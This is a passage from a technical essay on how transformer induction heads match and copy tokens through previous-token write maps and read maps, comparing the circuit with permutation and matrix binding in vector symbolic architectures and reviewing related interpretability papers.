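In the text "A B ... A", the previous-token head leaves B + RA at B's position. It also writes at the last position, which then holds A plus a copy of the preceding token. The induction head compares these two sums through its read map M.

Let x_q be the current token's vector and i the position under comparison. The score is

(x_q + R x_(q−1))^T M (x_i + R x_(i−1)),

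which multiplies out to four terms. The last column of the table gives the position that would win if a term were large for equal tokens and small for unequal ones.

| Term | What it compares | Position that would win |
|---|---|---|
| x_q^T M R x_(i−1) | current token with the token before i | just after an earlier copy of the current token |
| x_q^T M x_i | current token with the token at i | an earlier copy of the current token |
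| x_(q−1)^T R^T M x_i | previous token with the token at i | an earlier copy of the previous token |
| x_(q−1)^T R^T M R x_(i−1) | previous token with the token before i | just after an earlier copy of the previous token |

Only the first term directs attention to the continuation. The second is interference from the token at i, and would make the model predict that A follows A. The last two come from the query's previous token. In "X A B ... X A", the third would raise the score of the first X and the fourth that of the first A, but the head should attend to B. Position vectors, leakage and the output of other heads add more terms of the same kind.

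Elhage and colleagues write this expansion for two-layer models in general, and describe the first term as the minimal way to build an induction head. The query's previous token can also be useful. If a second head supplies the token two back with its own write map R_2, the term x_(q−1)^T R^T M R_2 x_(i−2) compares the tokens one step further back on both sides, so the induction head can match "X A" instead of A alone. In other two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw first-layer heads that attend a little further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

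### What the read map has to do

The wanted term depends on M and R only through their product, the match matrix MR. If MR is c times the identity, the term equals c(x_q · x_(i−1)), which is c when the two token vectors are equal and have length one, and close to 0 when they are nearly orthogonal. M also has to keep the other three terms small, so it must respond to tokens in their original form on the query side and to copies on the key side.

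A head of limited rank can't make MR a multiple of the identity on the whole space, but it doesn't have to. The softmax cancels anything that adds the same amount to every position's score. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* includes a small simulation that happens to illustrate this. It uses an identity match matrix and six random vectors of 768 coordinates, repeated three times. All the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so even two unrelated vectors overlap by about 192, while a vector overlaps with itself by about 256. The attention still goes to the right positions, because only the difference of 64 matters. (The simulation computes the wanted term alone, and its author, Jordan Taylor, points out that a full circuit would have to suppress the others.)

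For each current token, x_q^T M R x must therefore be larger when x is that same token than when x is any other token in the text, by a margin large enough to outweigh the three unwanted terms.

A natural candidate for M is R^T, the transpose of R. The wanted term then becomes (R x_q) · (R x_(i−1)), the overlap between two copies. The interference from the token at i becomes (R x_q) · x_i, the overlap between a copy and an ordinary token vector. If R is random, copies of different tokens are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the token vectors, so the wanted term is large only when the two tokens match, and the interference is small. The terms from the query's previous token are also small, because they contain R R x_(q−1), a copy of a copy, which hardly overlaps with token vectors or single copies.

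### Scoring "A B C A"

In the six-coordinate example, R moves the first three coordinates into the last three. Its transpose moves the last three back into the first three and discards whatever was there. Suppose the text is "A B C A" and a start marker with a zero vector precedes it, so the first A receives no copy. The table leaves out the marker's position.

| Position | Stream | After M | Score |
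|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 (B) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 (C) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 (A) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The third column contains the text moved one place to the right: nothing, A, B, C. Each score is the overlap of one entry with the query, which is the stream at position 4. The query's last coordinate holds the copy of C, but it has no effect because it is always multiplied by 0. The scores are (0, 1, 0, 0).

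The softmax turns these into weights of 0.475 for B's position and 0.175 for each of the others. If M is ten times larger, the scores are (0, 10, 0, 0) and B's position gets 0.9999.

The head then copies. Its own output-value matrix has to read the token at the chosen position and leave out the copy stored with it, because otherwise it would pass on A along with B. If it reads only the first three coordinates, the weaker version of M yields

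0.35A + 0.475B + 0.175C.

A's share is as high as 0.35 because A occurs twice. The stronger version yields almost pure B. The output-value matrix must also turn B's input vector into the direction that raises B's output score. If a model used the same vectors for input and output, the A already present at the last position would compete with the B that the head adds. Taylor notes that the circuit would probably have to subtract A somewhere.

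In "A B A C A", B and C each follow an A. Both positions score 1, so the head copies B and C equally unless something else in the score favors the more recent one.

If the current token is new to the text, no position matches, but the softmax weights must still add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads they studied then attend to the start marker and contribute nothing. In the example, this would work if the marker had a fixed score of 5 and a match scored 10. The marker would take about 97% of the weight if none of the four other tokens matched, and less than 1% if one did.

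### A test for A, with no reconstruction

The expression x_q^T M s_i can be read in two ways. In the first, M s_i is a rough version of the token before i, and the head compares it with the current token. In the second, M^T x_q is the current token with the mark for "the token before" added, and the head compares it with the stored sum. Both give the same number. A real head maps x_q and s_i to short query and key vectors, typically of 64 numbers each, and takes their dot product, so it never computes either full-width vector.

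A is already available at the last position as the current token, so the head never reconstructs it from the stored copies. The head only measures how well each position's copy agrees with A, and the softmax selects a position from these scores. The head then copies B from that position's own vector, and B has never passed through R. Because the head never has to identify an unknown token, it also needs no clean-up step like the one in a VSA.

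The copies may have no other use. In the small image model studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the first-layer heads could affect the output directly as well as through the second layer. Removing their direct effect, while keeping the second layer's attention and values unchanged, reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. The direct effect contributed more earlier in training.

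### A read map built from outer products

The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues shows how training can find M. Along with the position-based matrix for the first layer, they give an explicit read map for the second:

M = Σ_k w(k) (R w(k))^T.

Here w(k) is the vector of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens that can be triggers. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that links a token to its own copy. Inserting M into the wanted term gives

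x_q^T M R x_(i−1) = Σ_k (x_q · w(k)) (R w(k) · R x_(i−1)).

The first factor is about 1 if k is the current token and near 0 otherwise. The second is about 1 only if k is the token before i. The sum is therefore about 1 if the current token matches the token before i, and near 0 otherwise. Every term contains R^T, so M equals (Σ_k w(k) w(k)^T) R^T, which is the transpose from before, limited to the tokens in the sum.

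R^T undoes R well enough to test for a match, so the formula doesn't need R's inverse. Gradient descent produces this kind of matrix by itself. When it adjusts M to raise the score between a query and a key, it adds a multiple of their outer product. If the query is A and the key contains RA, the update contains A(RA)^T. The first layer has already applied R, so training only has to associate the result with A. This is why Bietti and colleagues could freeze R at random values and still get a working circuit.

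The write map of an ordinary head has no inverse because its rank is too low. Even for a random square R, the exact inverse would be a poor read map. It would recover x_(i−1) perfectly, but R shrinks some directions almost to nothing, so its inverse magnifies them greatly. The interference x_q^T R⁻¹ x_i would then typically be about as large as the wanted score of 1. When the read map is the transpose, the interference is typically only about 1/√d.

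### The order of learning

Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified model with 128 dimensions, a vocabulary of 65 characters and five randomly chosen triggers per sequence. To find out which matrices depend on which, they froze some for the first 300 training steps. They tracked each matrix's recall, the share of inputs for which it scores the correct partner highest.

Training the attention matrices achieved nothing until the induction head's output matrix had learned to turn an attended character into a prediction of that character. The output matrix could learn this alone, while attention was still spread almost evenly over the text, although the model's predictions remained poor. After that, learning the read map with the first layer's attention frozen was easier than learning the first layer's attention with the read map frozen. Learning both together seemed to work better still.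 The circuit therefore tends to form from the output backwards, with the previous-token pattern forming last.

M can learn to read copies before there is a previous-token head to write them, because an untrained first layer attends evenly to all tokens so far and writes the average of their copies. B's position therefore already contains RA, though weakly and mixed with other copies.

They prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough to produce the circuit in a simplified setting. Each text has one trigger, which occurs once early on and again as the last token. The other tokens are random, the loss counts only the final prediction, and the gradients are averages over unlimited data.

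Training changes the output matrix first. While attention is even, the induction head receives only an average of the whole text. If the right answer is B, B must appear in the text, whereas any other token appears only by chance. Texts with the answer B therefore contain more B on average than texts in general, so the gradient links B's vector to B's output score. The predictions are still close to chance because the average doesn't show which token followed the trigger.

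The second gradient step updates M. The gradient now increases attention to positions that hold the right answer. B's position contains more of RA than the average position, since the positions before the first A contain none and the later ones contain it in more diluted form. The step therefore adds A(RA)^T to M, along with the corresponding term for every other trigger.

After this, the induction head attends to everything from the first A onwards, because all those positions contain some RA. The third step, in the first layer, corrects this. If each position attends more to the one before it, RA concentrates at B's position, which improves the prediction. The gradient therefore links every position to its predecessor. The link's strength at position t includes a factor of 1/t, which fits the experiments, where late positions are learned more slowly.

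The proof simplifies the model in several ways. For the step on M, Bietti and colleagues restrict the keys to the first layer's output and the queries to the original token and position vectors. This removes the interference from the token at i and both terms from the query's previous token. The theorem therefore shows that training can align M with R, but not that M learns to ignore the rest of the stream. For the step on the first layer, they replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation.

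The error bound for M is also loose. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of N, the wanted part is of order 1/T and the error can be of order T/N, so the result is guaranteed only if N is much larger than T². The trained models had N = 65 and T = 256, which does not meet this condition. Bietti and colleagues call one of their estimates crude and expect it could be much tighter.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that M can work on the full stream. Their keys and queries contained the full stream, and the model still learned to predict the characters after repeated triggers almost perfectly. The trained matrices also looked much like the formula, with the links from tokens to their own copies clearly the strongest. These links were weaker for capital letters, which are rarer in the data and therefore less often triggers, so MR was only roughly a multiple of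 the identity.

Bietti and colleagues found similar results on the recall measures when they trained all the parameters, including the token vectors, and added normalization and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

### Ordinary transformers on the same task

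In a separate, preliminary test, Bietti and colleagues used ordinary transformers with one attention head per layer and no frozen weights. They measured how often the models predicted the right character after a trigger that had already occurred in the sequence.

| Model | Triggers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | the same in every sequence | over 99% |
| Two layers | chosen anew for each sequence | 95% |
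| One layer | | about 55% |

With fixed triggers, the second-layer head mainly attended to the successors of those characters. With random triggers, it responded to any repeated character. Both results fit the formula for M, which sums only over possible triggers, so a head can perform well in training without matching tokens in general. The version with random triggers is the better model of an induction head that handles arbitrary repeated text.

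Random triggers also make the task harder because the head finds a continuation for every repeated character, but only a few characters are triggers. The model therefore has to select between the head's continuation and ordinary character statistics. This difficulty may explain some of the gap between 95% and 99%.

The one-layer result is well above the 1.5% expected from random guessing among 65 characters. Characters that follow triggers are probably unusually frequent in their sequence, so a model can often predict them without identifying which trigger they belong to.

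### Copying a position instead of a token

A second version of the circuit stores a position rather than a token. It relies on Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters the later head's queries instead of its keys. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions.

The first-layer head in this version is a duplicate-token head. At the final A, it attends to the earlier A and copies that token's position vector, p_j, to the last position. The induction head uses this copy as its query and compares it with the position vectors of the tokens in the text. Its read map includes a shift of one step, so the best match is position j + 1, which holds B. If D is the write map of the duplicate-token head, a suitable read map is

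M = Σ_t (D p_(t−1)) p_t^T,

which links the copy of each position to the position after it. In "A B C A", the last position receives D p_1, M links this to p_2, and the head copies B.

With K-composition, the first layer moves to the neighbouring position and the second compares tokens; Q-composition does these in the reverse order. The token comparison in Q-composition involves only original token vectors, so it needs no match between a read map and a write map. D still performs a kind of binding, but the filler is now a position, and the role is "where the current token occurred before".

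The current token always matches itself, so a duplicate-token head has to discount its own position. Otherwise it also copies p_q, which points to a position that doesn't exist yet and dilutes the useful part of what the head copies. If A occurred several times, the head copies an average of the positions of those occurrences, and the induction head splits its attention between the tokens that followed them.

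The version with Q-composition works only if the residual stream contains position vectors. GPT-2's does, but models with rotary encoding lack them, as do the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which add position information just before computing queries and keys. The induction head attends to B in both versions, so we can't tell them apart from its attention pattern. To show that a head is part of the K-composition circuit, we need evidence from its weights or from experiments that alter what its keys or queries contain.

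Ji-An and colleagues were mainly interested in the Q-composition version because it resembles a model of human memory. In that model, seeing a word again brings back the context in which it first appeared, and that context cues the words that came next.

### The lower bound for one layer

Both versions need two layers. A single ordinary layer fails because the key at B's position can't contain A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model that solves the task in some other way must be very large. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none.

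Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads and vectors of m numbers, each with p bits of precision. If it solves the task for every text of length n, then h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols, and for any token vectors, position encoding and final processing step.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has k secret bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob wants to know one of them without telling her which. If Alice may send only one message, she needs at least k bits, since she can't know which bit Bob wants. Now put the secret bits into a text of n = 2k + 1 symbols:

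e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 ... e_k f_k ?

Bob chooses the symbols e_1 to e_k. He uses "?" for the symbol before the bit he wants and 0 for all the others. A model that solves the task must end by outputting the symbol that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, each key and value depends only on its own symbol and position. A head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can compute her symbols' part of it without seeing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob m numbers for the weighted average of her values and one number for the logarithm of her total weight. Bob combines these with his own part to get the answer. The message's length is proportional to h × m × p, and it must be at least k bits.

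This argument fails with a second layer because, once a previous-token head has run, the vector at each of Alice's symbols also depends on the symbol that Bob placed before it, so she can no longer compute her part alone. The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues also avoid the bound because they mix neighbouring tokens, but they do so within a single layer.

Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only logarithmically with n, as long as the alphabet has at most n symbols. A one-layer transformer must therefore be exponentially larger than a two-layer one. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough for the basic copying rule, without any feed-forward layers. In its construction, the first layer doesn't need to compare tokens and the second doesn't need relative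 positions, which is also how the previous-token head and the induction head divide the work.

The bound describes growth with text length and rules out very little at ordinary model and text sizes. A layer of 12 heads that each pass on 64 numbers of 16 bits can carry 12,288 bits, while a text of 1,024 tokens in the proof contains only about 500 secret bits. The bound also applies only to models that are right on every possible text. It therefore doesn't by itself explain the 55% accuracy of Bietti and colleagues' one-layer model on 256 characters. That accuracy also depends on what training finds, and a solution that the bound allows may be very hard to learn.

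## How closely the circuit matches permutation binding

With permutation binding, B's position in the text "A B" would hold B + ρA. The previous-token head leaves B + RA there, which has the same form. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the same sum for a hypothetical transformer layer that only adds information about the previous token. They assume its matrix is orthogonal and far from the identity. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space, so it leaves lengths and overlaps unchanged. Permutations are orthogonal too, so this idealized layer would match permutation binding closely.

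Wattenberg and Viégas also list three ways real attention layers differ from classic matrix binding. The model contains nonlinear steps such as layer normalization, each head's output matrix has low rank, and nothing guarantees that the matrices are nearly orthogonal or far from the identity.

### Matrix binding

Reordering a vector's coordinates is the same as multiplying it by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, showed that a matrix of random numbers also works. Their scheme, Matrix Binding of Additive Terms (MBAT), marks a vector by multiplying it by a square matrix G with random entries, such as +1 and −1. They were thinking of the brain, where growth can hardly specify every connection in advance, and asked whether random connections could still bind.

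In MBAT, "the smart girl saw the gray elephant" becomes

GG(the + smart + girl) + G(saw) + (the + gray + elephant),

leaving out some extra vectors for grammatical information. "Smart" goes with "girl" because both carry two factors of G, while "elephant" carries none. To test whether "girl" is in the first phrase, they multiply its vector by G twice and take the overlap with the sum. In another version, each role has its own matrix, for instance one for the actor and one for the object. This version is closer to a transformer, in which every head has its own write map.

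Gallant and Okaywe treat permutations as a special case but see advantages in dense matrices. One is that noise in the matrix degrades the result more gradually. Another is that a dense matrix spreads each input coordinate over many output coordinates, which can make some problems easier to learn if a threshold follows. A previous-token head has no threshold between its value and output matrices, so this second advantage doesn't apply to R.

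Multiplying by a dense random matrix with entries of +1 and −1 makes a 1,000-coordinate vector about 32 times as long. A term with two factors of G is then about 1,000 times as long as an unmarked one, which has almost no effect on their sum. Gallant and Okaywe suggest rescaling after each binding. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Gallant, 2022) instead uses random orthogonal matrices, which preserve length exactly at any depth of nesting.

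### Matching as unbinding

Reordering two vectors in the same way doesn't change their overlap. If we undo the shift in both ρx and s, we therefore get

(ρx) · s = x · (ρ⁻¹s).

For example, let x = (5, 2, 7, 1) and s = (3, 0, 1, 2). Shifting x one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping to the front, gives (1, 5, 2, 7), whose overlap with s is 3 + 0 + 2 + 14 = 19. Shifting s one place to the left instead gives (0, 1, 2, 3), whose overlap with x is 0 + 2 + 14 + 3 = 19.

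The two sides are the two earlier readings of the match score. The left side marks the token, and the right side removes the mark from the sum. Gallant recommends the second method for testing several candidates because it unbinds the sum only once.

An induction head whose read map is the transpose of the write map computes

x_q^T R^T s = (R x_q) · s = x_q · (R^T s).

If R is a permutation or any other orthogonal matrix, R^T is its inverse, so query-key matching is the same as unbinding exactly and then comparing. For other matrices the equation still holds, but R^T s contains only a distorted copy of the stored token. The model computes each position's key once and reuses it for every later query, which is the same saving Gallant describes.

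### The conditions for binding

*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) starts from Plate's three conditions for binding: the output must be unlike the inputs, similar inputs must give similar outputs, and an inverse must exist. It classifies eleven VSAs by whether the output resembles the inputs, whether binding a second time undoes the first, and whether unbinding is exact or approximate. MBAT with orthogonal matrices produces outputs unlike its inputs, and a separate operation unbinds them exactly. The paper leaves permutations out of the comparison because they work much the same way in every VSA, but a cyclic shift has the same three properties as this version of MBAT.

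A head's write map fits better among the schemes with approximate unbinding. One of these, vector-derived transformation binding, builds a matrix from the role's vector, binds by multiplying by it and unbinds with its transpose. The circuit can use R and R^T in the same way, but its R comes from training rather than from a role vector. Schlegel and colleagues note that Plate's own scheme, also in this group, uses an approximate inverse because an exact one is less robust to noise. For the same reason, R^T can be a better read map than R⁻¹.

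Orthogonality alone doesn't satisfy Plate's first condition. Minus the identity is orthogonal and has an exact inverse, but it only flips the input's sign. For a random unit vector x, the average overlap between x and Rx is the sum of R's diagonal entries divided by d. This is 1 for the identity, −1 for minus the identity and 0 for a cyclic shift. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its average overlap is about 1/d. Training could produce an R with any average overlap between −1 and 1, or one outside this range.

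Any write map meets the second condition in that it gives very similar tokens very similar copies. A low-rank map can also give similar copies to quite different tokens, which a permutation never does.

The table compares the options in 768 dimensions, with 64-dimensional heads. The entries of the general random matrix are scaled so that it preserves vector lengths on average.

| | Permutation | Random orthogonal matrix | General random matrix (MBAT) | One head's learned write map |
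|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Yes, the reverse reordering | Yes, the transpose | Almost always, but it magnifies noise | No |
| Length | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged on average | Depends on training and on the token |
| Overlaps between vectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed by about 0.036 | Preserved at best within 64 dimensions |
| Output unlike input | Yes, if few coordinates stay in place | Almost always | Almost always | Not guaranteed |
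| Rank | 768 | 768 | Almost always 768 | At most 64 |
| Number of roles | One per power, until the cycle repeats | One per power or per matrix | One per matrix; powers are less stable | One |
| Marking before or after layer normalization | Same result, apart from learned factors | Nearly the same result | Nearly the same result | Can give different lengths |

### Why permutations and rotations have similar cross-talk

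If two vectors u and v have the same role, marking both with that role's permutation or orthogonal matrix leaves their overlap at u · v, so marking adds no cross-talk between them.

If only v carries the mark, the stray term is u · ρv. When the coordinates of v are independent random draws, permuting them leaves the distribution of v unchanged, because the reordered draws are still independent. Rotating v also leaves its distribution unchanged if the coordinates are normally distributed, since that distribution is the same in every direction. In both cases the typical overlap with u is 1/√d.

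In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) derive a formula that covers both kinds of matrix. Their networks store a sequence by multiplying the current state by a fixed matrix at each step and adding the next symbol. To recover a symbol, they undo the multiplications applied since it was added and pick the candidate that overlaps most with the result. With n symbols stored in d dimensions, the correct candidate outscores a wrong one on average by about √(d/n) standard deviations of the wrong one's score. For 12 symbols in 768 dimensions, that is 8 standard deviations.

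This formula does not depend on the type of matrix. Simulations with an alphabet of 27 symbols matched the theory for permutations, circular convolution and random orthogonal matrices.

A general random matrix is slightly worse. It changes each overlap by a random amount, typically 1/√d, on top of the 1/√d that unrelated vectors already have. Together these come to about √2/√d, so vectors in the same role have about 40% more cross-talk.

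### Why a low-rank map is neither

In the best case, a head reads 64 orthogonal directions and writes them, without rescaling them, to 64 other orthogonal directions. In this case, R rotates a 64-dimensional part of each token and drops the rest. Applying R^T to the copy returns only that part.

By the earlier estimate for random tokens, a copy then overlaps with itself about 8 times as strongly as with another copy. With a permutation or a full rotation, the ratio is about 28. Making R larger doesn't help, because it raises both overlaps equally.

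Dhayalkar proposes fitting known VSA operations, such as a fixed permutation, to what a head does. Low rank limits how high the similarity can be. A matrix of rank 64 can have a cosine similarity of at most √(64/768), or about 0.29, with any orthogonal matrix in 768 dimensions, when each matrix is treated as a list of numbers. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about how well the head binds. A fairer test would compare R with a rotation only on the dimensions that the head reads.

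Learning can make up for some of the loss. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a low-rank matrix still allows recovery of vectors that keep nearly their full length when it is applied. A random token vector loses most of its length, but a head can learn to read the directions in which tokens differ most.

A learned map can also change the length of the copied vector, whereas a permutation preserves it. If R is doubled and the read map is its transpose, the wanted score quadruples, while interference from the current token at the same position only doubles. This makes the match easier to distinguish from the current token, but not from copies of other tokens.

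### What layer normalization changes

Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The next matrix can absorb these last two steps.

Subtracting the mean from a vector removes its component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A permutation doesn't change this direction, so permuting before or after the subtraction gives the same result. A rotation usually does change it, but the subtraction removes on average only 1/768 of the squared length of a random 768-dimensional vector. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) found means below 0.05 in GPT-2 small, both in the word embeddings and in intermediate vectors for several prompts.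 They conclude that subtracting the mean distorts angles very little.

The division matters more for matching. It scales the current token and the copy by the same factor, so their relative strength stays the same, but the factor differs between positions. Suppose two positions both follow an A, and other layers have made the residual stream vector twice as long at one of them. After normalization, the copy of A is half as large there, so its match score is half as high. The softmax can then strongly favor the other position, even though the head wrote both copies at equal strength.

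### Longer offsets

One permutation can mark many places in a sequence, because applying it k times marks the token k places back. A cyclic shift of 768 coordinates restores the original order after 768 steps, so the token 768 places back would have the same mark as the current one. Frady and colleagues therefore require a matrix whose cycle has around as many steps as there are dimensions. If a third of the coordinates return to their places after 256 steps, a vector and its copy from 256 steps earlier overlap by about a third. A permutation that only swaps pairs of coordinates provides just one new role, because applying it twice restores the original. A random orthogonal matrix almost never has an exact cycle.

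The recurrent networks of Frady and colleagues produce these matrix powers automatically because they apply the same matrix at every step. A transformer head runs only once per position. A second head could mark "two before" with its own write map R_2, but each additional offset would need another head, and R_2 need not be related to RR.

Alternatively, a second previous-token head in a later layer can copy the neighbour's vector along with the copy already in it. If its write map is R′, then in "X A B" it reads A + RX at A's position, and B's position ends up with

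B + RA + R′A + R′RX.

Each further step back needs another layer. Low rank makes this chain fragile, because R′ can pass on RX only if it reads the directions R writes to. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, R′ reads only about a twelfth of RX's squared length.

In the earlier example with six coordinates, applying R twice gives zero for every token, because R reads only the first three coordinates and writes only to the last three. The separation that keeps A and B apart therefore also prevents us from reusing R for the token two back. A different map R′ could read the last three coordinates, but it would have to write them to additional coordinates to avoid mixing them with the other tokens.

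Rotary encoding applies a fixed rotation i times at position i, which provides something like unlimited powers of a permutation. Dhayalkar compares it to the permutations that VSAs use for order. But the usual form of rotary encoding rotates only the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and not the values that the head copies. A token copied from two positions back therefore arrives with the same mark R as a token copied from one position back.

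The rotations would also be weak marks on their own. With the standard range of frequencies, most pairs of coordinates barely turn from one position to the next, so a random vector rotated by one position still has an average overlap of about 0.97 with the original. The rotation is orthogonal, but its output is far too similar to its input to meet Plate's first condition.

### Nearly orthogonal weights in GPT-2

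Knittel and colleagues interpret each attention layer as a series of VSA operations, in which the query, key and value matrices unbind, the weighted average bundles, and the output matrix binds again. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head's value matrix would unbind A from the role of current token, and its output matrix would bind A to the role of "the token before". The induction head's key matrix would then unbind A from this second role. This reading fits the circuit well and splits R into two steps.

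To test whether the weights suit such operations, they multiplied matrices from GPT-2 small by their own transposes. If a matrix consists of nearly orthogonal vectors, the product has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. They found strong diagonals for the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. Their attention examples come from individual heads rather than all heads combined.

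For one head, though, near-orthogonality means less than it would for a full square matrix. A head's output matrix contains 64 vectors of 768 numbers. Multiplying it by its transpose to get a 64 × 64 table shows whether these vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other. If they are, the head writes its 64 numbers to the stream without distorting them much, but the table doesn't show what the head dropped before writing them.

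The other order gives a 768 × 768 table of rank 64, which can't be close to the identity. With 64 orthogonal vectors in random directions, the diagonal entries would average 0.083 and the others would typically be about 0.010. A plot would still show a clear diagonal, even though the head doesn't use eleven twelfths of the dimensions. Knittel and colleagues recognize this limit when they describe each head as keeping the first few dimensions of a larger transformation and setting the rest to zero.

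The twelve heads of a layer could together form a full rotation if their combined value matrix and combined output matrix were both orthogonal, because the sum of the twelve write maps would then be orthogonal too. But this sum would act on a single token only if all twelve heads attended to the same position. When just one head attends to the previous token, B's position receives only that head's 64-dimensional share of A.

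Strong diagonals are also weak evidence of learned binding, because a matrix of independent random numbers has them too. They don't show that any head can read what another writes, since two unrelated matrices can each be nearly orthogonal.

In another experiment, they looked at communication between components more directly by trying to reproduce the input weights of feed-forward neurons as plain sums of word embeddings and of vectors that heads or other neurons write. In the middle layers, 30 to 50% of neurons reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, mostly with sums of up to 40 vectors. However, long sums can fit easily, even when the vectors are random. If one could choose freely from 50,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the sum of the 40 closest to any target would have a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Their search was more restricted, so 0.6 isn't the exact chance level.

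One of their short sums is more convincing. It combines three output directions, each from a different head in layer 1, and has a similarity of 0.72 with the input weights of a neuron in the same layer. Three vectors picked from 50,000 random ones would reach only about 0.26. This suggests that some components read specific directions that heads write to, although this component is a feed-forward neuron, not an induction head. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary and tested only GPT-2 small.

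### Two bindings in one circuit

Dhayalkar's reading of keys as roles is compatible with describing an induction circuit's keys as holding the filler, A, because the two descriptions apply to different steps.

The first binding happens inside a position, where R marks the filler A as "the token before". The second binding uses A as the role for B, because the induction head takes its key from RA and its value from B at the same position.

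The second binding is close to Smolensky's tensor products. Without the softmax, a head with query q, keys k_j and values v_j would output

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_j^T) q.

The sum in brackets is a single matrix that stores each key-value pair as an outer product. In "A B C A", it would link A to B and B to C, and multiplying it by the query A would return mostly B. A real attention head keeps the pairs separate and compares the query with each key before it adds any values. This lets the softmax suppress poor matches, but the memory the head needs grows with the length of the text.

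Dhayalkar expects attention to work best as binding when the keys are nearly orthogonal, the attention weights concentrate on few positions, and normalization keeps the geometry consistent. In an induction head, the keys come from the copies that the previous-token head wrote, so whether they are nearly orthogonal depends on R. If R gives two tokens nearly the same copy, the second binding can't keep their continuations apart, however well the values represent those continuations.

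### Is this only slot allocation?

A critic might say that R just stores A in another place, as a computer stores two values in two registers, and that this is not binding. The six-coordinate example looks like this kind of storage, with the current token in the first three coordinates and the previous token in the last three.

Smolensky's tensor products give exactly the same result if the role (1, 0) stands for "current token" and (0, 1) for "the token before". A tensor product binds a role to a filler by multiplying the whole filler by each number in the role and writing the results side by side. With A = (1, 0, 0), the role (0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is RA in the example. If the roles are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead, A as the previous token becomes (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6, 0, 0). No coordinate now belongs to one role alone, but the overlaps are unchanged. Slots are therefore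 a special case of binding, and whether they are visible depends on the choice of coordinates.

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe matrix binding as writing to slots, but point out that these slots can overlap, with no clear geometric boundary between them. The circuit still differs from permutation binding in degree. It is closer to slots because one head's copies stay within 64 dimensions, while a permuted vector spreads over the whole space.

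Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "binding" means. Gayler reserves the word for a kind of multiplication and lists permutation as a separate operation that protects vectors from the other operations. By that definition, permutation binding wouldn't count as binding either.

Both descriptions lead to the same problem for researchers looking for meaningful directions in the stream. If a direction v represents some property of the current token, Rv represents the same property of the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. In their example, a researcher finds the direction for toxic content in the previous token and subtracts it to make the model's output less toxic. This might do little if the model relies more on the direction for the current token. They describe this as plausible but don't report observing it.

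### A role that the model can't query

In the circuit, the role "the token before" exists only as a matrix in the weights. No vector in the residual stream represents it, so a later layer can't take the role as an input or look up which role A has.

VSAs with role vectors can answer such questions. Schlegel and colleagues use an example from Kanerva, in which a record for the USA binds "currency" to "dollar" and "capital" to "Washington", and a record for Mexico binds the same roles to "peso" and "Mexico City". If binding is its own inverse, binding the two records together and then binding the result with "dollar" gives a noisy version of "peso". This answers "What is the dollar of Mexico?" without specifying the currency role.

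When roles are matrices, finding out which role a token has requires trying each matrix in turn. Gallant and Okaywe do this when they look for two words in the same phrase. They compare the sentence with the pair unmarked, marked once and marked twice, and take the highest score. They also add vectors such as "actor" to a phrase so that the role itself can be searched for. A pure previous-token head would gain little from such a label, because the head writes at nearly every position and the label would be the same each time.

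The objection is correct, but it applies equally to permutation binding, where the role is also an operation rather than a vector. It distinguishes both from schemes with role vectors, so it gives no reason to think the circuit is unlike permutation binding. The limit also matters little for copying, because an induction head always queries the same role and only the token changes. In the second binding, the token A serves as the role, and the model can query it because A is the current token. The limit would matter for a task in which whether to match the token one or two positions back depends on the text. The model would then need a separate match for each offset and a way to choose between them.

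## Where the noise comes from

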